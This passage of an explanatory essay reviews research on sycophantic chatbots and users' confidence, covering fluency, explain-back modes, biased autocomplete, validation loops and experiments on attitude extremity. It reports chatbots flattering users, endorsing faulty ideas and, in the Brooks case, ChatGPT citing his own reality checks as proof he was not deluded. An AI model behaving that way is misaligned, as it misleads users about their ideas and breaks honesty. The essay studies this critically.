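The user can also mistake refinement for progress, because each round produces a longer, better organised and more technical text. Anyone would prefer the piano teacher's letter to her original question, but only the presentation of her idea has improved.

Without a chatbot, it is harder to improve the text while neglecting the idea. To write a six-week plan by herself, the teacher would have to decide what each child should play and when. She might notice that two of the evening pupils never practise in the morning because of swimming. She would have to plan around such problems, and one of them might make her doubt the idea. A polished plan would then be modest evidence that somebody had thought about the details. A chatbot can write an equally polished plan in seconds without anyone having considered her pupils.

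Psychologists have tested parts of this account. According to research that Nguyen cites, people are more inclined to believe a statement in a legible font and to accept an idea they have met before. They seem to treat ease of thinking, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign of accuracy. A chatbot that keeps restating the user's idea in clear prose would make that idea easier to read and more familiar.

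Fluency can't explain the appeal of technical language, though. Jargon and computer code are harder to process than plain words, so if fluency were the cause, they should make an idea less believable. Brooks didn't know what his Python programs did, yet they seem to have strengthened his belief. Perhaps technical text persuades because it resembles the work of experts, and the chatbot's plain summary then makes the idea easy to process. The resemblance to expert work would be a separate mechanism and would need its own test.

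The central conjecture, that users see improvement in the text as improvement in the idea, also needs a direct test. Researchers could take people's hunches and have a chatbot polish the wording of some, find evidence about others, and leave the rest alone. If polishing alone made people think their hunch more likely to be true, the conjecture would be right. Polishing isn't the only cause of misplaced confidence, since people in the 2-4-6 experiment stayed confident in wrong guesses without any polished prose.

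### Measuring the feeling and the grasp together

Explanations by current models increase felt understanding. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of how various AI systems reach decisions, with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised felt understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, with the largest gains among people who knew least about such charts. The experiment didn't test whether participants could read the charts better, so the increase in felt understanding may have been justified.

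Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, measured both. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to a standard chatbot or to one of three alternative modes:

- In the explain-back mode, the chatbot answers a question and then asks the user to explain the answer in their own words. It corrects misunderstandings and decides whether to ask again.
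- In the contrastive mode, the chatbot offers counterarguments and plausible wrong answers, which the user can argue against or use to revise their view.
- In the guided-hints mode, the chatbot breaks the problem into steps and at first withholds the solution. After attempting a step, the user can press a button for a hint or the full answer.

Participants spent up to eight minutes learning an academic concept and up to fifteen on a logic puzzle about weighing coins. After each task they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded. On the concept task, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 but averaged only 1.90 marks out of 3. On the puzzle they averaged 1.40 out of 4. Both averages were the lowest of the four groups.

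The explain-back group had the closest match between feeling and performance, with a rating of 4.32 and an average of 2.36 marks out of 3. With both measures converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the standard group's rating was 91 and its score was 63, while the explain-back group's rating was 83 and its score was 79. The comparison is crude because rating points and marks aren't equivalent, but it suggests that the explain-back group's better match came more from higher marks than from lower confidence.

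The differences between the modes are less certain than these averages suggest. On the concept task, the four groups' grades didn't differ significantly (p = .156). On the puzzle, only the guided-hints group clearly beat the standard group after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .002). The paper's statistics for rated understanding are nearly identical to those for the grades, so it's unclear whether the groups' sense of understanding differed reliably. The standard chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the other modes' quizzes and summaries, so the modes themselves may not explain all the difference in learning.

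Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a wider gap between confidence and performance. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how the model would answer an altered version of the question, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The explanation raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700.

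Accuracy here means correctly predicting GPT-4's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Participants may also have grown more confident partly because they had already worked through the task once. Their written reasons show that an explanation helped when it included a criterion that also answered the altered question, and misled them when it included a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Some people who were misled this way abandoned a correct prediction.

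People can also feel helped without being right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Five groups of 25 people each received a different kind of explanation or none. Participants also said whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

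False trust, in this study, is the share of the answers people accepted that were actually wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Rated helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not asked | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Arguments for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
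| The model's full written reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Of the four kinds of explanation, people found one-sided arguments the most helpful, and these also produced the most false trust. But people who saw no explanation had even more false trust, because they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

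Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative, which is too harsh. Compared with no explanation, these explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Arguments on both sides did better, raising acceptance of right answers by 7.3 points and lowering acceptance of wrong answers by the same amount.

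Feeling helped can mislead people, most clearly when they read the model's full written reasoning. When they found it helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted it 35.6% of the time and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. The feeling was a slightly useful guide with one-sided arguments, where people judged correctly 59.6% of the time when they felt helped and 50.0% when they didn't.

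All these experiments show that an explanation can raise confidence more than competence in a single sitting. However, the researchers chose the questions, and no participant spent weeks developing an idea of their own. We don't yet know whether the gap widens with each round of refinement.

### When the feeling is a fair guide

A feeling of understanding can be a useful guide. *Getting a Grip on Insight* (2021), by the same research group that induced false insights with anagrams, reported that "aha" experiences predict correct solutions. The two findings are compatible because when someone solves a puzzle, the solution itself usually produces the feeling. In the anagram experiment, the feeling came from unscrambling a word, and people transferred it to the truth of the whole statement.

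Philosophers have also defended the feeling. Nguyen thinks that Trout's advice to ignore it and rely on tests and predictions may suit scientific communities that work on a problem for generations, but not one person who must decide by Friday. In *Discussion note*, de Regt (2004) replies to Trout by defending a pragmatic kind of understanding that matters to knowledge. He counts skill in applying a theory as part of understanding it. The test is then what a person can do with an idea, such as predicting which pupils will forget their pieces next week, rather than how clear the idea feels.

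The feeling's reliability also depends on what share of the claims a person encounters are true. Nguyen reports an analysis by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who used Bayes' rule to show that fluency is a good guide to truth when most of those claims are true, and a better one as the share rises.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of true explanations feel clear to a reader, and 40% of false ones do. A feeling of clarity then doubles the odds that an explanation is true. In a good textbook, where perhaps nine explanations in ten are true, the odds rise from 9:1 to 18:1, so a clear explanation is about 95% likely to be true. Among new theories of which only one in five is true, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, so a clear theory is still probably false.

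A chatbot can also change the other numbers in this calculation. If it can make 80% of false theories feel clear too, clarity no longer changes the odds. Brooks began by asking about pi, and the chatbot answered clearly and, as it usually does with textbook questions, correctly. His feeling of understanding was a fair guide at that point. Minutes later the chatbot was just as fluently explaining a theory that no textbook contained. The feeling may have been the same, but it had lost most of its value as evidence.

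Knowing the subject also helps. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, when participants who read one-sided arguments said they already knew the solution, 33.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 53.6% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. Participants were worst at judging whether to believe an explanation when they most needed one, though the comparison is loose because they classified their own knowledge.

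Finally, the feeling is more trustworthy where mistakes are easy to see. Nguyen points out that when a theory of bridge-building is wrong, bridges fall, and engineers can then revise their sense of what makes a sound design. Moral questions and large social theories have no such obvious test. Trout mentions an experiment in which rigorous, specially prepared feedback eliminated overconfidence, but he doubts that scientists ever get anything like it. If the piano teacher feels that a certain fingering will suit a child, she will hear within a week whether it does, and after twenty years that feeling is probably worth trusting. Her feeling about sleep and memory hasn't been tested this way, because nothing in an ordinary lesson would show her that she was wrong.

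## Why do users not notice that something is wrong?

A validation loop weakens four warnings that help people catch many everyday mistakes: surprise, unexpected difficulty, disagreement, and a listener's impatience. A piano teacher, for example, can tell that a fingering doesn't suit a child because the child stumbles.

People are surprised only when something they expected turns out to be wrong. If the teacher expects a pupil to remember Tuesday's piece on Thursday and he doesn't, she wonders why. In her conversation with the chatbot about bedtime practice, she never predicts anything about a particular pupil, so no prediction can turn out to be wrong. The chatbot's replies also build on her last message, so they seldom surprise her.

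People also take difficulty as a sign that something may be wrong, and the teacher might have noticed that sign if she had written the six-week plan herself. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant, fluent AI answers reduce the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people to monitor their thinking. The review calls the result "metacognitive laziness", which is a little unfair because people who meet no difficulty lose their usual reason to check.

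People also learn something when nobody disagrees. If a dozen colleagues have heard an idea and none has objected, it probably has no glaring fault. A user who reasons the same way about a chatbot will treat its lack of objections as strong evidence for the idea, even though the chatbot might have accepted the opposite idea too.

A friend who has heard about the theory three times this week gets impatient and changes the subject or gets ready to leave. Even if he hasn't found a flaw, he lets the speaker know that the theory is taking up too much of her time and his. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues point out that chatbots do not tire. Brooks talked to one for 300 hours in three weeks, far longer than any friend would have listened.

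### Steps too small to notice

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues argue that human metacognition suits slower exchanges with several people, where doubt and disagreement become visible over time. A chatbot's quick, fluent replies raise users' confidence, so they ask narrower questions, leave the checking to the chatbot and act sooner. They then bring that confidence into their next conversation.

The framework says that people's behaviour can drift as well as their thinking. For example, they may stop verifying political claims before sharing them. Drift can also spread from person to person. A user's new certainty may lower the standards of their whole household, including relatives who never use a chatbot, leaving fewer people around the user who would object.

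Suppose the piano teacher's confidence in bedtime practice rises by two percentage points every evening. In a month it goes from 30% to 90%, but she doesn't change her mind on any single evening. Her standards of evidence may have fallen over the same month. If so, thinking back won't help her much, because the belief looks well supported by her new standards. She would have to reread her first message, where she asked whether the pattern could be real, to see how far she had moved.

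Lopez-Lopez and colleagues say that drift is not inherently harmful, and someone learning Spanish with a chatbot also changes in steps too small to feel. Harmful loops don't always move in small steps, either. Brooks went from a textbook definition of pi to having "pierced the veil" in 36 messages, and he often suspected that something was wrong. The account fits people who never have such doubts better than it fits him. The framework also proposes four points at which users could intervene. Researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks or months to test the framework, because a single survey can't show a slow change.

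### Asking the chatbot whether it is real

Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, so his metacognitive monitoring worked at least some of the time. His metacognitive control was the weak point, because he usually asked the source he needed to check.

A chatbot's answer is evidence about a user's theory only to the extent that it would have been different if the theory were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot says "yes, this is real" to 95% of users who have made a real discovery and to 85% of users who haven't. By Bayes' rule, a yes multiplies the odds that the theory is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. This raises a one in 1,000 chance to about one in 900. A no would be stronger evidence, because it would cut the odds to a third of what they were.

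Asking the chatbot again can make things worse, because its answers within one conversation are not independent. A user who counted fifty yeses as fifty separate opinions would multiply the odds of a theory being right by about 260, raising its apparent probability from one in a thousand to 21%.

Asking the chatbot for verification also feels like diligence. ChatGPT encouraged this view by listing Brooks's requests for verification as evidence that he wasn't deluded. Someone who has just asked a chatbot whether she is fooling herself may feel that she has checked, and be less inclined to ask a person who might say yes.

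### Influence that people missed

Several experiments have compared how much a machine influenced people with how much they thought it had. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report a series with 1,401 participants. None of the participants talked with a chatbot, but the experiments measured gradual change closely.

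In one task, people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. A first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it labeled 65% of new sets "more sad". The human answers were inconsistent, and the program could predict them better by using their slight bias toward "more sad".

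Another 50 people then did the task with this program. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer, and could change theirs. The important measure was their first answer, given before they saw the program's. Working alone, these people had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the program, their first answer was "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. The average shift was large, at 0.84 standard deviations. A group that saw other people's answers instead showed no reliable change.

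Part of the difference came from the label. Participants who saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person still picked up its bias, though only to 55.3% in the last block.

A second task tested whether people noticed the influence. After watching a cloud of moving dots for a second, 120 people estimated what percentage had moved to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate program, a biased one whose answers were about 25 points too high on average, and one that made equally large errors at random in both directions. People overestimated by 0.6 points alone and by 2.7 points with the biased program, a small effect (0.28 standard deviations). In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased program. Their overestimates averaged 5.0 points and grew from block to block.

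Participants then rated the accurate program as having influenced them more than the biased one. But when Glickman and Sharot put both changes on a common scale, they found that the biased program had increased participants' bias about as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. Participants also rated the biased program as no more influential than the one with random errors, which hadn't biased them at all.

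Glickman and Sharot say the participants were unaware of the biased program's strong effect, but the ratings show only that people underestimated it compared with the accurate program's effect. The participants may have sensed some influence and preferred to credit the program that was right. Learning from a machine without noticing can also help people. With the accurate program, average errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

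Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, these programs also had a fixed bias, which often contradicted what people thought they had seen. A chatbot that follows the user's lead contradicts them less often, so its influence may be harder to notice. However, nobody could question the program about the dots, as a user can with a chatbot.

### Suggestions in the margin

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues tested a situation closer to ordinary chatbot use in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). They had 2,582 people write short essays on public issues, some with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

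In the first experiment described in Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As some of them typed, a tool suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Afterwards, their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. A third group read a list of the same arguments before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect.

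About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions were also closer to the view those suggestions supported. This finding is harder to interpret because the first experiment measured opinions only at the end, and people who chose to reject every suggestion may have differed from the others from the start.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, avoided this problem by measuring opinions weeks before the essay. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with the biased tool again shifted towards the tool's position, while the control group's didn't change.

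Most people who got the suggestions noticed neither the slant in them nor the shift in their own views. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Some may have been reluctant to admit its influence, but that wouldn't explain why they thought the suggestions were balanced.

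The researchers told some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the tool was biased, but both groups' opinions shifted as much as those of people who got no warning. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the senior author, Mor Naaman, said "nothing helped". This suggests that real people may not protect themselves as the informed users in the mathematical models did, by giving a flattering chatbot's replies less weight. People who know about a bias may not know how much to discount the tool's suggestions, or may not discount them at all while they are busy writing.

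Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to find the mechanism. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the tool's arguments fresh in mind. The first two explanations would apply to the piano teacher, who has sent several messages describing bedtime practice as a method. The study measured only short-term effects, so it can't show whether these changes in opinion last or accumulate.

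### Judging one's own work

AI help can also distort people's estimates of how well they are doing. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once before answering each problem. They averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had done the same problems without help in an earlier study. But they believed they had got 16.5 right.

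Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average rating was 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one had the higher rating 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For 36 of the 246 participants, the ratings were no better than guessing at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

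Before they began, participants predicted that they would get 16.0 of the 20 problems right with the AI. After finishing, they raised the estimate by half a point, which made it less accurate. They seem to have learned very little about their performance from doing the problems. They also thought that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7 problems, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. Much of their error may therefore have come from overestimating the chatbot, since someone who expects a tool to get nearly everything right will expect the same of answers produced with it.

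Participants with more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, though the correlation was weak (0.21). A second study of 452 people, which paid participants for assessing themselves accurately and included its own group without AI, found the same overall pattern.

However, using AI doesn't always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and every group did better than it had predicted. People in the group without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 points, and those who had used AI without added feedback or rewards did so by 0.53. The differences among the groups could easily be due to chance.

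The law school problems also had an answer key, so Fernandes and colleagues could tell people how far off they were, but no such key exists for chronoarithmics.

### Users who do notice

Many people recognise flattery and dislike it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments, written by 54,014 people in the second half of 2025, from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One person described screaming inwardly whenever a reply began by complimenting the question.

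Stock praise such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic" made some users suspicious. Some people tested the chatbot against things they already knew. One startup founder proposed business ideas with obvious faults, and ChatGPT supported every one. Others compared its answers with those of another chatbot, a search engine or a book. Users also noticed that its answer reversed when they rephrased a question, and a few pretended to be somebody else to see whether its opinion would change.

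Noshin and colleagues' study can't show what share of users notice sycophancy. They collected posts by searching for 73 words related to it, so they mostly found people who had already recognised something like it, while users who believe the compliments have no reason to complain. By their rough word-based estimate, only 0.26% of users raised the worry that praise inflates people's opinion of themselves.

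Some users noticed the chatbot's affirmation and wanted it. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often looked for agreement as emotional support, so recognising sycophancy gave them no reason to stop.

Users may notice a flattering tone much more easily than one-sided evidence, because they can't see what a reply has left out. The Reddit users who caught more than flattery had to check the reply against something else, such as their own knowledge, a second source or the answer to a reworded question. A person with a new theory often has little knowledge to check the chatbot against, because the theory is new to everybody.

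The autocomplete study supports this distinction. Its suggestions argued for one side without needing to flatter the writer, and most people thought they were balanced. In the 2-4-6 experiment, enthusiastic praise did not measurably reduce people's chances of finding the rule, but the choice of examples made a large difference. Users may therefore be best at spotting the tone of sycophancy, which is its less harmful part. This is an inference, because none of these studies varied tone and evidence separately and asked the same people which they had noticed.

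Noticing a chatbot's enthusiastic tone could even falsely reassure users. The piano teacher might cross out "significant contribution" in her letter, feel that she has corrected for the chatbot's enthusiasm, and send the rest. Brooks called ChatGPT a "hype man" but kept talking to it. According to The Transmitter, "Silicon sycophants", a 1990s paper by Fogg and Nass, showed that a computer's flattery can affect people even when they know it is flattery. The Transmitter also reports that people in recent experiments often described sycophantic models as fair.

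### When the sense of reality changes

Nielsen and Osler argue that long exchanges with a chatbot could alter a person's sense of what is real and ordinary, which they call existential drift. They object that treating the problem as a failure to notice a mistaken belief or a biased source, as the discussion has so far, may miss this deeper change. They contrast existential drift with epistemic drift, Morrin and colleagues' term for a gradual loss of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge.

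One explanation comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience. It starts from Edmund Husserl's idea that people live in a world they mostly take for granted. That world seems objective partly because other people live in it too, see it from their own positions, and sometimes correct one another. A chatbot has no such position, but it can respond as if it shared the user's situation, and the user may take its agreement as confirmation from another person. Over time, the user's private view of things could come to feel like the ordinary one.

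Checking beliefs one at a time might not reveal such a change. A man for whom secret watchers have become part of everyday life could check whether a particular van is following him and correctly find that it isn't, but still have the background sense of being watched that made the van seem suspicious. For this reason, Nielsen and Osler doubt that "reality testing", the ability to tell one's own imaginings from the outside world, fully captures what goes wrong in psychosis.

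They describe two forms that existential drift might take. In one, the person feels a tension between the world they share with the chatbot and everyone else's world, which could serve as a warning. In the other, the chatbot's apparent understanding hides the signs of isolation. Someone with a strange idea that nobody else shares would normally feel alone with it. If a chatbot seems to share the idea, they may feel that they still belong to a common world while they are moving away from it.

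Nielsen and Osler call these two forms speculative and offer no measurements. They think most users are at little risk because a chatbot is only one of many influences in their lives, and that people who are isolated or already struggling are at greater risk. They do not consider the drift necessarily a sign of illness, since something similar happens in cults and conspiracy groups, although those groups involve other people, unlike a conversation with a chatbot.

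Brooks's recovery is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this idea, because checking one belief once, with his second question to Gemini, led him to give up all the rest. But he asked that question only after the silence of junior researchers had begun to seem strange to him, so his sense of how people ordinarily behave had survived, or had started to return, before he checked anything.

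## What happens to people's beliefs in experiments?

Experiments can test whether chatbots usually strengthen people's beliefs, which one man's history can't show. They randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and compare their beliefs afterwards. The results so far seem to conflict. Sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme about politics and surer that they were right in a quarrel. But a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their first leanings in ordinary decisions about money, work and fairness.

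### Flattery compared with criticism

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, some with a version instructed to challenge them, and some with the ordinary version. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation.

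*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. A challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's. The researchers had predicted that ordinary GPT-4o would also make people more extreme, but it had no significant effect.

The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, which also used Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of validation and facts separately. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to a validating chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a challenging one. When the chatbots only validated or only disagreed, the two groups didn't differ. One-sided facts therefore seem to have changed people's attitudes,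 while validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable.

People who had talked to validating chatbots also rated themselves more favourably against the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

The effects were much larger in personal conflicts. In two experiments from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, without knowing that the forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what "they" had done, then rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. In a third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an endorsing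 or a disapproving chatbot.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between the endorsing and disapproving versions, in points on a scale from 1 to 7. Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected these judgements. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who received the disapproving version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the endorsing version.

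These differences don't show how much of the change came from flattery, because the comparison chatbot was pushing users the other way. In the political experiments, comparing the validating and challenging chatbots directly would have given a difference of 4.96 points in extremity, but nearly half of that came from the challenging one. Cheng and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects because they had no neutral group. They explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

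In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare sycophantic and neutral chatbots, with 1,099 people discussing interpersonal conflicts. One conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so this finding and the earlier one can both be true. But they suggest that much of the difference in the earlier experiments came from the criticism.

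That would still matter in practice, because the endorsing chatbot in the live experiment approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do. Someone who consults a commercial chatbot instead of a frank friend misses the friend's criticism and may never apologize.

### Flattery compared with no advice

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that decided without a chatbot, so it could test whether using one leaves people worse off than deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each person ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how much tax somebody owes. The decisions came almost unchanged from an earlier study by other economists, so the two researchers couldn't pick problems likely to produce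 a particular result.

Participants read about each decision and said which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of their decisions immediately. Before making the rest, they talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes, starting with a prewritten message that mentioned their leaning. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with either ordinary or more sycophantic instructions.

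Even the ordinary version was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning and 38% opposed it. It also agreed with participants more than it disagreed in each of the 30 tasks.

If people had taken this at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the two groups' average choices, in standard deviations, and calculated how the chat changed it:

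change in the gap = (effect on people leaning up) − (effect on people leaning down) = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

People who leaned towards a larger amount, such as more money in the stock fund, chose less after the chat, and people who leaned towards a smaller amount chose more. Without a chat, the gap between the two groups was 1.03 standard deviations. A few minutes with a sycophantic chatbot closed about a fifth of it. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. It widened by an amount that was at least marginally statistically significant in only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

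The chatbot narrowed the gap, but 82.3% of the 249 experts surveyed in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields had predicted that the gap would widen. Only 10.0% predicted that it would narrow by as much as it did. The experts made these forecasts just after predicting how sycophantic the chatbot would be, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that this may have made them more pessimistic.

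Part of the narrowing is an artefact of three tasks that offered only two options. Someone who leans towards an option and then picks it can't go any further in that direction, so any wavering narrows the gap. When the researchers replaced the choices in those tasks with participants' certainty about them, the overall narrowing fell by about a third, to 0.134 standard deviations, but was still clearly different from zero.

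In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the ordinary chat. The other 23 tasks have no correct answer, so narrowing there isn't necessarily an improvement, and people may simply have moved towards whatever the chatbot treated as sensible.

### A stronger dose

The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The share of considerations supporting their leaning rose from 62% to 77%. The gap barely narrowed, and its change (−0.033 standard deviations) was indistinguishable from the change with no chat. Flattery pushed people towards their first leanings, but at this level it only cancelled the opposite effect of the advice.

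Participants also said how sure they were that the right decision lay on one side or the other of a set point, such as sending more than half of the $3. After the more sycophantic chat, the two groups were 0.12 standard deviations further apart on this question than people who had decided alone. They had become surer of the side they started on, but their choices were no more extreme. The ordinary chatbot did not have this effect.

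A study that recorded only choices would have missed this added confidence. It may do little harm in a single decision, since the person sends the stranger the same amount either way. In a validation loop, however, the user carries it into the next message. Batista and Griffiths likewise found that participants in their number puzzle stayed confident when their accuracy did not justify it.

### Do people allow for the flattery?

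Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to flatter them, and that people correct for it. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot's best estimate is that $500 of the $1,000 should go into the stock fund, but it shifts its advice by $100 towards what the user already favors. It tells a cautious user $400 and a bold one $600. If both users know about the shift, they correct for it and both choose $500, even though each received biased advice.

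If the chatbot shifts its advice by $250 but users allow for only $100, the cautious user hears $250 and corrects it to $350, while the bold one hears $750 and corrects it to $650. The advice still contains the same information, but it does less to bring their views together. Users who expect no flattery have the same problem with the milder chatbot, because they take its $400 or $600 at face value.

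This account fits two results. The unusually sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one did, and the ordinary one narrowed it less among people with less experience of AI. The gap narrowed by 0.26 standard deviations for participants who used AI tools at least weekly and by 0.10 for the others. But frequent users may differ in other ways, for instance by asking better questions.

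Other evidence shows that people can recognise flattery, but not that they correct for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, a 2026 study of how people rate chatbots, participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. However, they were answering questions about sycophancy, and the chatbots differed greatly. Participants in the political experiments thought their validating chatbots were unbiased, and people warned about a biased autocomplete tool still shifted their opinions. Even the ideal reasoners that Chandra and colleagues simulated couldn't fully correct for flattery.

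A simpler explanation is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't considered. Someone deciding alone may never think of the arguments against the view they lean toward, but even with a sycophantic chatbot, more than a third of the considerations it raised were against that view. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, where it mentioned a number close to that answer. The gap didn't narrow more in longer chats, so extra time to think is probably not the reason.

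The two explanations are compatible, because people can only discount flattery if the flattering replies also contain some information. Conlon and Schwardmann call their analysis of mechanisms exploratory, and they didn't ask participants how much flattery they expected. A direct test would change how much flattery people expect while keeping the chatbot the same.

### Whether other chatbots would do the same

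The result would mean little if the chatbot in the experiment had been unusually frank, so the researchers sent the 60 ready-made opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the stronger version. There has been no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

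This is good evidence about first replies but weak evidence about replies much later in a conversation. Nearly all the sycophantic failures that Pulipaka and colleagues found came after the first reply. A model that starts out as balanced as its competitors may not stay that way when a user keeps returning to the same idea.

Participants also liked the stronger version slightly less than the ordinary one. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. In the conflict experiments, by contrast, people said they were about 13% more likely to return to the endorsing chatbot than to the disapproving one. People may dislike criticism without wanting more praise than they already get.

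### Changed opinions and stronger ones

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found the same pattern of preferences. They had 200 people discuss three proposals with GPT-5.4-mini: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each participant talked to one of four personas, which differed only in their instructions. The objective persona was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the soft-sycophantic one to disagree very gently, and the hard-sycophantic one to agree even if that meant sacrificing factual accuracy. The baseline persona had no such instructions.

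The first column of figures below comes from a separate test in which a user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The other columns give the share of discussions with each outcome.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
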